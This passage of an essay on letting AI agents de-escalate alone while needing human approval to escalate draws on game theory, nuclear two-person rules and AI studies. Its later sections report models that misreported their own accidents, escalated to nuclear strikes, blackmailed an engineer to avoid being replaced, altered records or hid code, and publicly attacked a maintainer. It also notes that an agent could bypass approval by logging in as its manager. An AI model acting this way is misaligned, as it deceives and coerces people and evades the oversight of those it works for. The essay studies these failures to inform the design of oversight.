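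The company might get much of the same benefit by making the agent more reluctant to escalate. An agent that proposed escalation in only 70% of hostile cases and 1% of accidental ones would make 9.5 false escalations and miss 15 attacks. With *S* at 100 and *D* at 10, the total loss would be 1,100, only slightly more than under the rule, and the company would not have to wake anyone at night. It is uncertain whether anyone can build such an agent. But since software can supply reluctance, an approver has to contribute better judgment or new information, and one who grants nearly every request does neither.

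Reviews also take time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the gains from evaluating projects more thoroughly against the cost of evaluation. In the example, when false escalations are the more harmful mistake, approval reduces losses by 3,755 units over 92.5 requests, or about 41 units per request. If each review causes a larger loss than that, including the damage done while the agent waits, the company would be better off letting the agent act alone, and even better off with the ban.

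### Why the agent can back down alone

The same formula explains why the agent doesn't need approval for a pause. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to pause when the company needs it does 20, again with invented numbers. The agent should then pause whenever the chance that a pause is needed exceeds about 5%. A manager's opinion would rarely push the probability below that, so waiting for her would gain little while the bad traffic continued. Each request would also take attention she needs for judging threats.

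The objection is that some concessions, such as handing over a password, could do more harm if mistaken than a false escalation would. For these, the formula gives a high threshold, so a human should decide.

### Mistakes that echo

The payments company and the retailer deal with each other every day, so the response to one incident affects the next, unlike in the example of 1,000 separate incidents. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For the two companies, cooperating might mean handling each other's requests promptly, and defecting might mean slowing them down.

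A well-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It does well if nobody makes mistakes. If both agents use it and one slips, they can retaliate against each other indefinitely:

| Round | Payments agent | Retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects in reply |
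| 4 | Defects in reply | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects in reply |

Only another mistake breaks the pattern, and that mistake may leave both agents defecting in every round. If small random errors continue over a long enough match, each agent cooperates only about half the time.

The asymmetric rule can stop this echo even if only one company adopts it. In round 4, the payments agent would need approval to retaliate, so it keeps cooperating while it waits. The retailer's agent saw it cooperate in round 3, so it cooperates too, and after that neither agent has a defection to retaliate against. The rule doesn't stop the echo if the manager approves the retaliation at once.

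*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares several other ways to limit the damage, including generosity, which means letting some defections go unanswered, and contrition, which means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without hitting back. Generous tit-for-tat works very well against players who haven't adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat works even better against players who have adapted. An agent that can de-escalate without approval can use either strategy, but it can be contrite only if it knows the mistake was its own.

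Too much restraint can be exploited. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) explains that *Forgiver*, a strategy that does well when players move in turn, has to recover from errors quickly without letting habitual defectors take too much. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) supports forgiveness in theory, but its result applies when errors are rare and players care a great deal about the future. It therefore doesn't cover an intruder who wants one night's access to the retailer's network and doesn't care about the future of the relationship.

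### Slow to anger, fast to forgive

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on how people handle such errors. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another. In the main version, the computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1 in 8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate, which is roughly the payments agent's position when the bad traffic arrives.

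A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. Players cooperated in 32% of rounds when the partner gained 3 points, and in 49% to 61% when the partner gained more.

The researchers distinguished *leniency*, which means not retaliating after the first defection, from *forgiveness*, which means retaliating but later returning to cooperation. With the largest benefit, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 66% of cases when the error rate was 1 in 8 and in 77% when it was 1 in 16, but in only 42% when there were no errors. The difference between 66% and 42% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Forgiveness was less common, at 32%, 47% and 19% in the same three conditions. Many players said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error.

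The researchers then estimated how common each strategy was and used simulations to calculate what it would earn against that mix of players. These are the expected points per match for five of the strategies, with a 1 in 8 error rate:

| Strategy | Lenient | Forgiving | Benefit 1.5 × cost | 2 × | 2.5 × | 4 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | No | No | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Defect for good after any defection | No | No | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
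| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Defect for good after three bad rounds in a row | Yes | No | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

When the benefit of cooperation was 2.5 or 4 times its cost, the two highest levels, leniency or forgiveness alone earned about a fifth more than never cooperating again after one defection. Combining the two added almost nothing at 2.5 times the cost and a little at 4 times. For a company, this suggests that avoiding permanent retaliation over a single incident matters more than choosing the ideal form of restraint.

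Leniency did badly when cooperation brought little benefit. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, players who waited for two defections in a row before retaliating would have earned less than half as much as those who always defected. The payments company and the retailer gain a great deal from working together, so leniency makes sense between them, but much less so toward a stranger the company does no business with.

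Lenient players can also be exploited. When the benefit of cooperating was 4 times its cost, a player who defected in the first round and then retaliated only after two defections in a row would have earned 0.2% more than a player using the best strategy anyone used. When the benefit was twice the cost, the best exploitative strategy would have earned about 5% more. There was no sign that players used these strategies, but they had only 90 minutes to learn the game. An opponent with weeks to probe an agent's behaviour might well find a similar strategy.

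FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one repeat of the experiment, in 2016, as successful. But the participants were playing a game in which they won or lost a few dollars and knew the error rate in advance. A company doesn't know how often the retailer's systems will malfunction or whether an opponent is disguising attacks as malfunctions.

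The asymmetric rule makes the agent more lenient, because the agent can't retaliate until someone agrees. How much more lenient depends on the approver. An agent whose manager approves every request within a minute will retaliate nearly as readily as before, but if the manager is asleep, the agent may not retaliate even after a tenth incident.

The rule allows the agent to forgive but doesn't require it to. If the manager approves slowing the retailer's requests, the agent can keep retaliating for as long as it chooses. The company can prevent this by giving each approval an expiry time. The agent would then have to restore normal service after, say, two hours unless the manager approved an extension.

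## What two-person rules for nuclear weapons show

Launching a nuclear missile is the best-known example of an act that nobody may carry out alone. Under the two-person rule, which the US Air Force applies to its land-based missiles, at least two authorised people must take part, so that one person's mistake or malice cannot cause a launch. Similarly, the payments agent needs its manager's approval to disable the retailer's servers. The resemblance is only partial, because the missile crew is not asked to judge whether launching is a good idea.

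### From order to launch

The United States has kept Minuteman missiles in underground silos since the early 1960s. Two officers in a buried launch control centre look after ten of them, and only the president can order a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch centre that is now a historic site:

1. An alarm sounds, and the officers hear a coded message over a speaker.
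2. They check that the message is authentic. A second National Park Service account adds that they do this with codes from a locked box and that both must agree.
3. They open a small red safe, and each takes one of two launch keys.
4. They put the keys into separate consoles and strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy repeats them.
5. They turn the keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
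6. A second "vote" arrives from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.
7. The silo doors open and the missiles leave.

The crew would have finished in less than five minutes. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the current Minuteman III, that the officers must turn a key and three other switches together.

These steps establish only that the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. The president can give it without anyone's agreement. When Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, the Air Force discharged him. The asymmetric rule requires more of the payments company's manager, who has to decide whether an attack on the retailer is justified.

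### What a coded lock adds

Two officers who conspired could defeat a rule that only required two people. A *permissive action link* guards against this. This device prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without entering a code, which the people guarding the weapon need not know. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where the United States worried that an allied country's forces might seize or use them. American commanders had resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and thought a faulty one might disable a weapon in wartime.

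Minuteman crews also need a code to "enable" a missile before their keys will work. An officer quoted by Wiese compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol.

A code protects very little if everyone knows it. Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, claims that until 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeroes before launch, and that they all knew this. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

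A two-person rule can also fail if one person can obtain what two people are supposed to hold separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a secret review of Minuteman before it entered service, found that maintenance procedures let a lone technician reach the decoders in a silo and learn the launch codes. Given enough time, he could then generate two launch commands and fire a whole squadron of 50 missiles. The committee wanted decoders that would erase their codes as soon as anyone gained access. An AI agent could similarly bypass human approval if it could log in as its manager.

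### Can one crew stop another?

A launch centre can vote for a launch only if both officers turn their keys, so either officer can block that vote by refusing. The approval rule has the same asymmetry between acting and refusing. But one officer can't block a launch by the whole squadron, because a squadron of 50 missiles has five launch centres, and two other crews can supply the votes that her crew withheld.

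A crew can also try to cancel, or "inhibit", a launch that another crew has started. Blair's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* (Time, 2010) explains that if a crew attempts an unauthorised launch, the missiles wait about 30 minutes so that other crews can cancel the command. But one crew can't block an authorised launch this way because, as Wiese explains, several launch centres can override one that tries. The U.S. Air Force committee had asked for this in 1961, when it said no single launch officer should be able to inhibit a launch permanently.

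The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what happens if nobody responds. Wiese quotes an officer as saying that one crew can't launch by itself. In Blair's account, an unauthorised command takes effect after the wait unless somebody cancels it. In October 2010 a fault cut off 50 missiles in Wyoming from their launch centres for 45 minutes, longer than the wait. Blair argued that nobody could have cancelled an illicit launch then, though he called this a remote, worst-case scenario, and an intruder would also have needed the unlock codes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), that they had no sign of hacking and that the missiles could not have launched accidentally. Their response addresses the risk of accidents better than the risk of sabotage, which was Blair's concern.

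Under the asymmetric rule, an agent must always treat an unanswered request to escalate as denied. The payments company should test whether its software does this by disconnecting the manager's phone and seeing how the agent responds.

The committee also found that cancelling a launch could be dangerous. In the Minuteman design of 1961, if an inhibit order followed a launch order, the missiles stayed primed, and a single launch order from a different centre would then fire them. The committee said the crews would by then be "quite trigger happy". It recommended that the system reset itself after a short delay. The payments company could make the same mistake if its software kept an approval active after the manager had called off the attack.

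### The arithmetic of two keys

Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of turning a key when he shouldn't and a 1% chance of failing to turn it when he should, and that the officers err independently. These figures are invented. The United States classifies its real performance data, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* points out.

If each officer has an independent 1% chance of erring, the probability of a wrongful launch is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, because both must err. A proper launch needs both to act correctly, so the probability that it fails is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. Adding the second key makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a proper launch fails.

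The Air Force reduces the risk of a failed launch by having more crews than it needs. If any two of five crews can launch, two would have to act wrongly to cause a wrongful launch, and at least four would have to withhold their votes for a valid launch to fail.

| Who must act | Wrongful launch | Failure to launch |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 1.99% |
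| Any two of five two-person crews | 0.00001% | 0.00008% |

The last row leaves out inhibit commands and the possibility that an enemy has destroyed some launch centres. Even so, it shows that a designer with enough people can make both mistakes rarer at once.

The payments company could try the same thing with five managers. If one manager's approval is enough and the agent may ask each in turn, the chance that at least one wrongly approves is about 4.9%, nearly five times as high as with a single manager. If the agent needs approval from any two of the five, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and a justified request fails only if at least four managers wrongly refuse. This requires five people who can answer at night, so a small firm probably can't do it.

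### A warning that fools everyone

All of these figures depend on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. The U.S. Air Force committee thought that assumption was "not appropriate" for people in similar environments. It had no systematic data, but it noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tended to come in spurts. It proposed a barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch, and suggested that two people were too few when 50 missiles might launch at once.

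A barrier may keep one officer from copying the other, but it doesn't protect against false information that reaches both. Suppose a false signal that would convince anybody arrives in 0.5% of cases. The chance of a wrongful launch is then at least 0.5%, no matter how many officers must agree. That is fifty times the figure for two independent officers.

Something similar happened in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite sites and found no missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. The officers had to check outside the data on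 their screens, as the payments company's manager does when she phones the retailer.

The committee was also sceptical of the tiny probabilities of accidental launch that engineers had specified for the equipment. It thought the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher than those numbers. There is the same reason to doubt the last row of the table.

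### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the *always/never dilemma*. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order an attack, and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A second key helps prevent unauthorised launches, while spare launch centres and airborne command posts help ensure that ordered launches go ahead.

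Wiese uses the Air Force's names for the two aims. "Positive control" is the ability to launch on the president's order, and "nuclear surety" is the ability to prevent any other launch. The programme that screens missile crews serves both aims by trying to remove people who might launch without orders and people who might refuse to turn their keys.

Refusal is therefore a fault in a missile officer, even though the two-key system makes it easy. The asymmetric rule can tolerate refusal when the payments company can still respond the next day, but a country under nuclear attack may have lost its missiles by then.

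### Two decisions on 27 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows what can happen when one side escalates without approval and the other waits for it. On 27 October 1962 Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The officers on duty could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, and two of his subordinates, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, ordered the attack without asking Moscow. The next day the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told Pliyev by telegram that they had acted too hastily, when a peaceful settlement was already taking shape.

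Kennedy had approved a plan to retaliate at once if the Soviets or Cubans shot down a U-2, according to the official record of his advisers' meeting on 23 October. The target would be the anti-aircraft site most likely to have fired. He had also authorised the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to order the attack if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile action was very clear.

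Kennedy was available. On the tape of the meeting on 27 October, he calls the shooting an escalation by the other side. Neither he nor his advisers knew that Moscow had not ordered it. He still held back the strike that day, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

This supports giving the decision to escalate to somebody who can see the whole dispute. Kennedy was exchanging letters with Khrushchev and knew how close they might be to a settlement, while the generals in Cuba were deciding what to do about one plane. It gives less support to the idea that humans are generally restrained, since the generals fired on the plane and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large air attack on Cuba.

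McNamara's authority shows that a pre-authorised response can fail to account for later events. Kennedy approved the plan before negotiations had progressed, and its conditions covered the attack and his availability, but not whether a settlement was near. If Kennedy had been out of reach on the 27th, McNamara could have followed the plan correctly and still ruined the negotiations. The payments company could reduce this risk by making its agent's pre-authorised responses expire whenever the two companies start negotiating.

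### If nobody is left to approve

A rule that requires approval gives an enemy a reason to attack the approver. Strategists call an attack on a country's leaders and their communications *decapitation*. According to Blair (2014), both superpowers were highly vulnerable to it during the Cold War and kept this secret. Declassified American studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the political and military leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

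One remedy is *pre-delegation*, in which a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower issued such instructions in 1957 for cases in which commanders couldn't reach him, and Kennedy left them in force throughout the Cuban crisis. The Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day, and he passed similar authority down to officers who regularly lost contact with him.

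A later plan went further, calling for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was killed or went missing in an attack, even if only one of the two countries was responsible and had used conventional weapons. In October 1968, President Johnson replaced it with a plan for a limited response against the country responsible.

Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that pre-delegation, which authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, may frustrate an enemy's plan for a first strike but raises the risk of unauthorised use or of use by someone confused in battle. It can also fail to deter if it is kept secret, because an enemy who doesn't know that commanders can retaliate may still think it worth killing the president. The American government didn't officially confirm the practice until 1998.

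The Soviet Union automated part of the process with a system called Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. Former Soviet officers say the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that would broadcast orders to the surviving missiles. The same officers say the Soviet Union considered but rejected a fully automatic version. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the United States has no automatic trigger for its land-based missiles.

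Perimeter had a defensible purpose. A leader who believes his country will retaliate even if he is dead has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. A narrow pre-authorised response might similarly help the payments company's manager. She could take longer to judge a serious request if she knew the agent could already block the worst of the traffic.

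### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will, or should, control nuclear weapons or decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent statement | What the statement covers |
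|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems, and ultimate human responsibility |
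| United Kingdom | Joint paper with the United States and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| France | Report to the 2026 conference, recalling the joint paper | The same |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations on military AI | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

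In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese version, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, specifies human control "instead of AI". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting was a success. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the American policy also covers the information that reaches the president.

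UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, from December 2025, addresses the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications but, like most Assembly resolutions, does not bind states. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The American and Chinese presidents may have a chance to go further at the APEC summit in November 2026.

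A state could keep most of these promises without giving a human much control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical automated system that processes all the satellite and radar data and gives a national leader a confident recommendation to launch. The leader makes the decision, so a human is in the loop, but the leader knows only what the system has reported.

### Why humans also control stopping

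The asymmetric rule would require a human only for the decision to start nuclear use, but American policy also promises one for the decision to end it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promises a human in the loop for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The Trump administration's report to the NPT conference in May 2026 repeated the promise for both decisions.

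The Review doesn't explain why it includes stopping, but other passages suggest a reason. They say that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons, it would try to end the war with as little damage as possible and on the best terms it could get. They also say China should understand that nobody can coerce the United States into ending a war on unacceptable terms. The decision about when to stop is therefore part of the bargaining, and a machine that ceased fire on its own might give away leverage the president meant to use.

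An enemy could also exploit an automatic stop. If Chinese or Russian planners learned which signals made American forces cease fire, they could try to forge them.

Stopping a missile salvo partway can be harmful. The U.S. Air Force committee noted in 1961 that missiles had to arrive within 30 seconds of one another to overwhelm the missile defences that planners then expected. A salvo that stopped partway might start a nuclear war without achieving its military purpose. Yet the committee wanted a way to interrupt a salvo in case the first missiles had been launched by mistake. According to Time, nobody can recall a Minuteman or destroy it in flight, so an interruption would stop only the missiles that had not yet launched.

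There is little reason to think the word "terminate" reflects a whole theory. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that defence officials found the idea odd when he first suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions. He thinks the sentence got into the Review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about. In his own view, a human must make only the first decision, and AI might make many others after that.

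Ending a nuclear war is also a much bigger step than pausing. In a launch centre, the closest thing to a pause is an officer leaving her key where it is, which she can do without permission until a valid order arrives. Ending a war on agreed terms is more like the payments company settling its whole dispute with the retailer. The company could let its agent suspend work without approval but require the manager to decide how long the suspension may last and on what terms the dispute ends.

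## Whether AI agents back down when they are free to

The asymmetric rule allows the payments agent to back down but doesn't make it do so. An agent that always prefers to fight on will send its manager repeated requests to escalate and never back down. The closest evidence comes from simulated nuclear crises, in which researchers let AI models choose how far to go, and from cases in which models coerced or attacked people.

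### Thirty options, eight of them unused

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met in six games and each model also played a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and how far it could trust the other side.
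2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and shifted territory toward the side that had chosen the more escalatory one.
5. If a side had acted at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised its action by one to three steps. Only that side knew it was an accident.

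The models picked from 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. The options' scores, which the models couldn't see, ran from −95 for complete surrender through 450 for a limited nuclear strike to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Eight options scored below zero, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of the eight in any game, even when it was losing.

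The most accommodating choice the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which scored zero. They chose it 45 times (6.9% of their decisions). A side that has advanced and then returns to its earlier positions has withdrawn, in the sense used here, so the models may sometimes have backed down, though they never offered the other side anything new. Payne classes this choice as the status quo and concludes that no model ever withdrew.

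At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models' behavior differed a good deal, and one model's behavior changed sharply when the scenario had a deadline. The win rates below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of a nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
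| Average action score without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action score with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 looked like the safest of the three models, reaching the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of them. It reached that level in every game with a deadline. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win an entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won. It still showed some restraint. Both times it reached full nuclear war, an accident had escalated a less extreme choice, whereas Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

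The effect may not be due to the deadlines alone, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming storylines. A company should still be wary of an agent it has tested only when there was plenty of time.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. He says that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but this count doesn't separate opponents who escalated from those who stayed at the same level. The rate of de-escalation after nuclear strikes was lower, at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. If models respond to each other's threats this way in ordinary disputes, the payments company loses little by making its agent ask before it threatens anyone.

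The models sometimes escalated even when they understood how escalation spirals work. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it backed down. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but then launched several nuclear strikes because it thought backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

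Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation privately notified the model that its action had been unintended and prompted it to consider saying so, but no model ever told its opponent. Some planned to benefit from looking more reckless than they were. Models that saw an opponent's accident tended to attribute it to the opponent's character, whereas many volunteers in the Harvard prisoner's dilemma experiment, who knew errors were likely, blamed error.

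The AI models showed no contrition, even though they had information that the mistakes were their own. If a fault makes the payments agent flood the retailer with requests, promptly admitting it may be the easiest way to de-escalate. Under the four-question test, the agent might have to refer that message to a human, because the company can't take back an admission. The company's lawyers could approve a standard fault notice in advance, and the company could then require the agent to send it.

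### What the game rewarded

The models had good reasons not to concede. The side that chose the more escalatory action took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose ground. A large enough lead ended the game, and a peaceful settlement earned no points.

The scenario texts also discouraged backing down. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. In another, the leader was told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The models also had to show that any action milder than the one they expected from the opponent was strategically optimal, whereas for an equal or harsher action they had to explain why they accepted the risk.

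So the refusal to concede was partly good play, but probably not only that. The symbolic gesture scored −5, barely below the return to pre-crisis positions that models chose 45 times, so the models should have lost very little extra territory by choosing it. Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder for the models than escalation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, and no humans played the same game for comparison.

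In one game that went differently, GPT-5.2 played itself with no deadline. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons, and the game ran its full 40 turns. Neither side conceded anything in this game either, but the two restrained players were able to keep the dispute from growing.

### The same model in three tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the rewards for winning. It asked eight models to advise a named country in 151 short scenarios, with no opponent and no score. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, with the answers in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

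Half of the scenarios, 76, were about escalation. The model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Models recommended no escalation in 32% (GLM-4.7) to 58% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. They recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 8% to 23% of answers, and every model recommended actual strikes in less than 2%. This is much milder than the behaviour in Payne's games.

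"No escalation" only means going no further, and the list of answers didn't include a concession. The researchers reran a sample of prompts from all four of their subjects with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In 28 of those cases, at least one of two reviewers thought the model's own proposal came close to its usual answer. Of the other 12 proposals, eight leaned toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force. So the fixed list hid some milder advice, but probably not much.

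The arms-control questions come closer to testing whether a model will make concessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recommended no escalation more often than any other model, advised against cooperating with arms-control agreements in 69% of answers. So a model can be reluctant to use force and still oppose compromise, although refusing a treaty is much less serious than attacking someone.

The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 11% a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another. A manager would therefore learn very little from watching the payments agent pause sensibly in one demonstration.

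The language a model reasons in can change what it does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of a board game. The model advised a country with nuclear weapons against one that had none and could not retaliate. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed a win. He ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

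When its side was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When only a launch could avoid defeat, the use of Japanese made little difference to how often it launched. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

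A further experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using the version in which Claude was far ahead:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered more. Telling the model to do all its analysis in English, a seemingly harmless instruction, also raised launches from 40% to 93%. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which could have affected the results, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese.

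Few of these restrained answers were de-escalation. In the examples that Touchent reprints, a model that declines to launch chooses full-scale conventional war instead. Under the game's rules, that was the mildest move sure to stop the other side from gaining ground.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Study | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win territory from an active opponent | Never conceded; reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% with one |
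| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a country, with nothing to win | Recommended no escalation in 36% of answers and nuclear use in almost none |
| Touchent | Win against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but nuclear use was far more common in the two that gave the model a contest to win than in the one that only asked it for advice. The payments company should therefore choose its agent's goal carefully. The same model could behave very differently if told to "resolve this incident at the lowest total cost to both companies" than if told to "make the retailer stop".

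### Coercion outside war games

Unlike war games, in which models are asked to consider force, the tests Anthropic published in June 2025 were set in fictional workplaces where coercion was not part of the job. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic tested 16 models, and at least some from every developer blackmailed people or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

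A summary by the website CalcSnippets (2026) gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 in some scenarios. This isn't the share of all agents facing replacement that would blackmail someone, because an agent at work can usually do something else.

The case also shows a gap in the approval rule, which depends on the agent and the approver being on the same side. In the test, the model targeted someone inside the organisation it worked for. If the payments agent ever tried to get something from its own manager, it could threaten her in the same message that asks for her approval. Copying every request to a second person would make that harder.

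Newer models do much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward have stopped blackmailing people in the tests, though it still considers the wider problem unsolved. In Anthropic's later case studies of simulated work, agents altered records and hid a code change. Neither act is a threat, so a rule about escalation might not catch them.

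In the February 2026 case, an agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied publicly with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent could have dropped the matter or offered its work to another project and lost almost nothing.

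The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's account, copied by the Longterm Wiki, the operator said they had set it up as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack appeared. We can't tell from one incident how often agents behave like this, and the operator's instructions may have played a part.

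The harm was hard to contain once the post was public. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotes he never gave, and that the site later admitted an AI tool had fabricated them.

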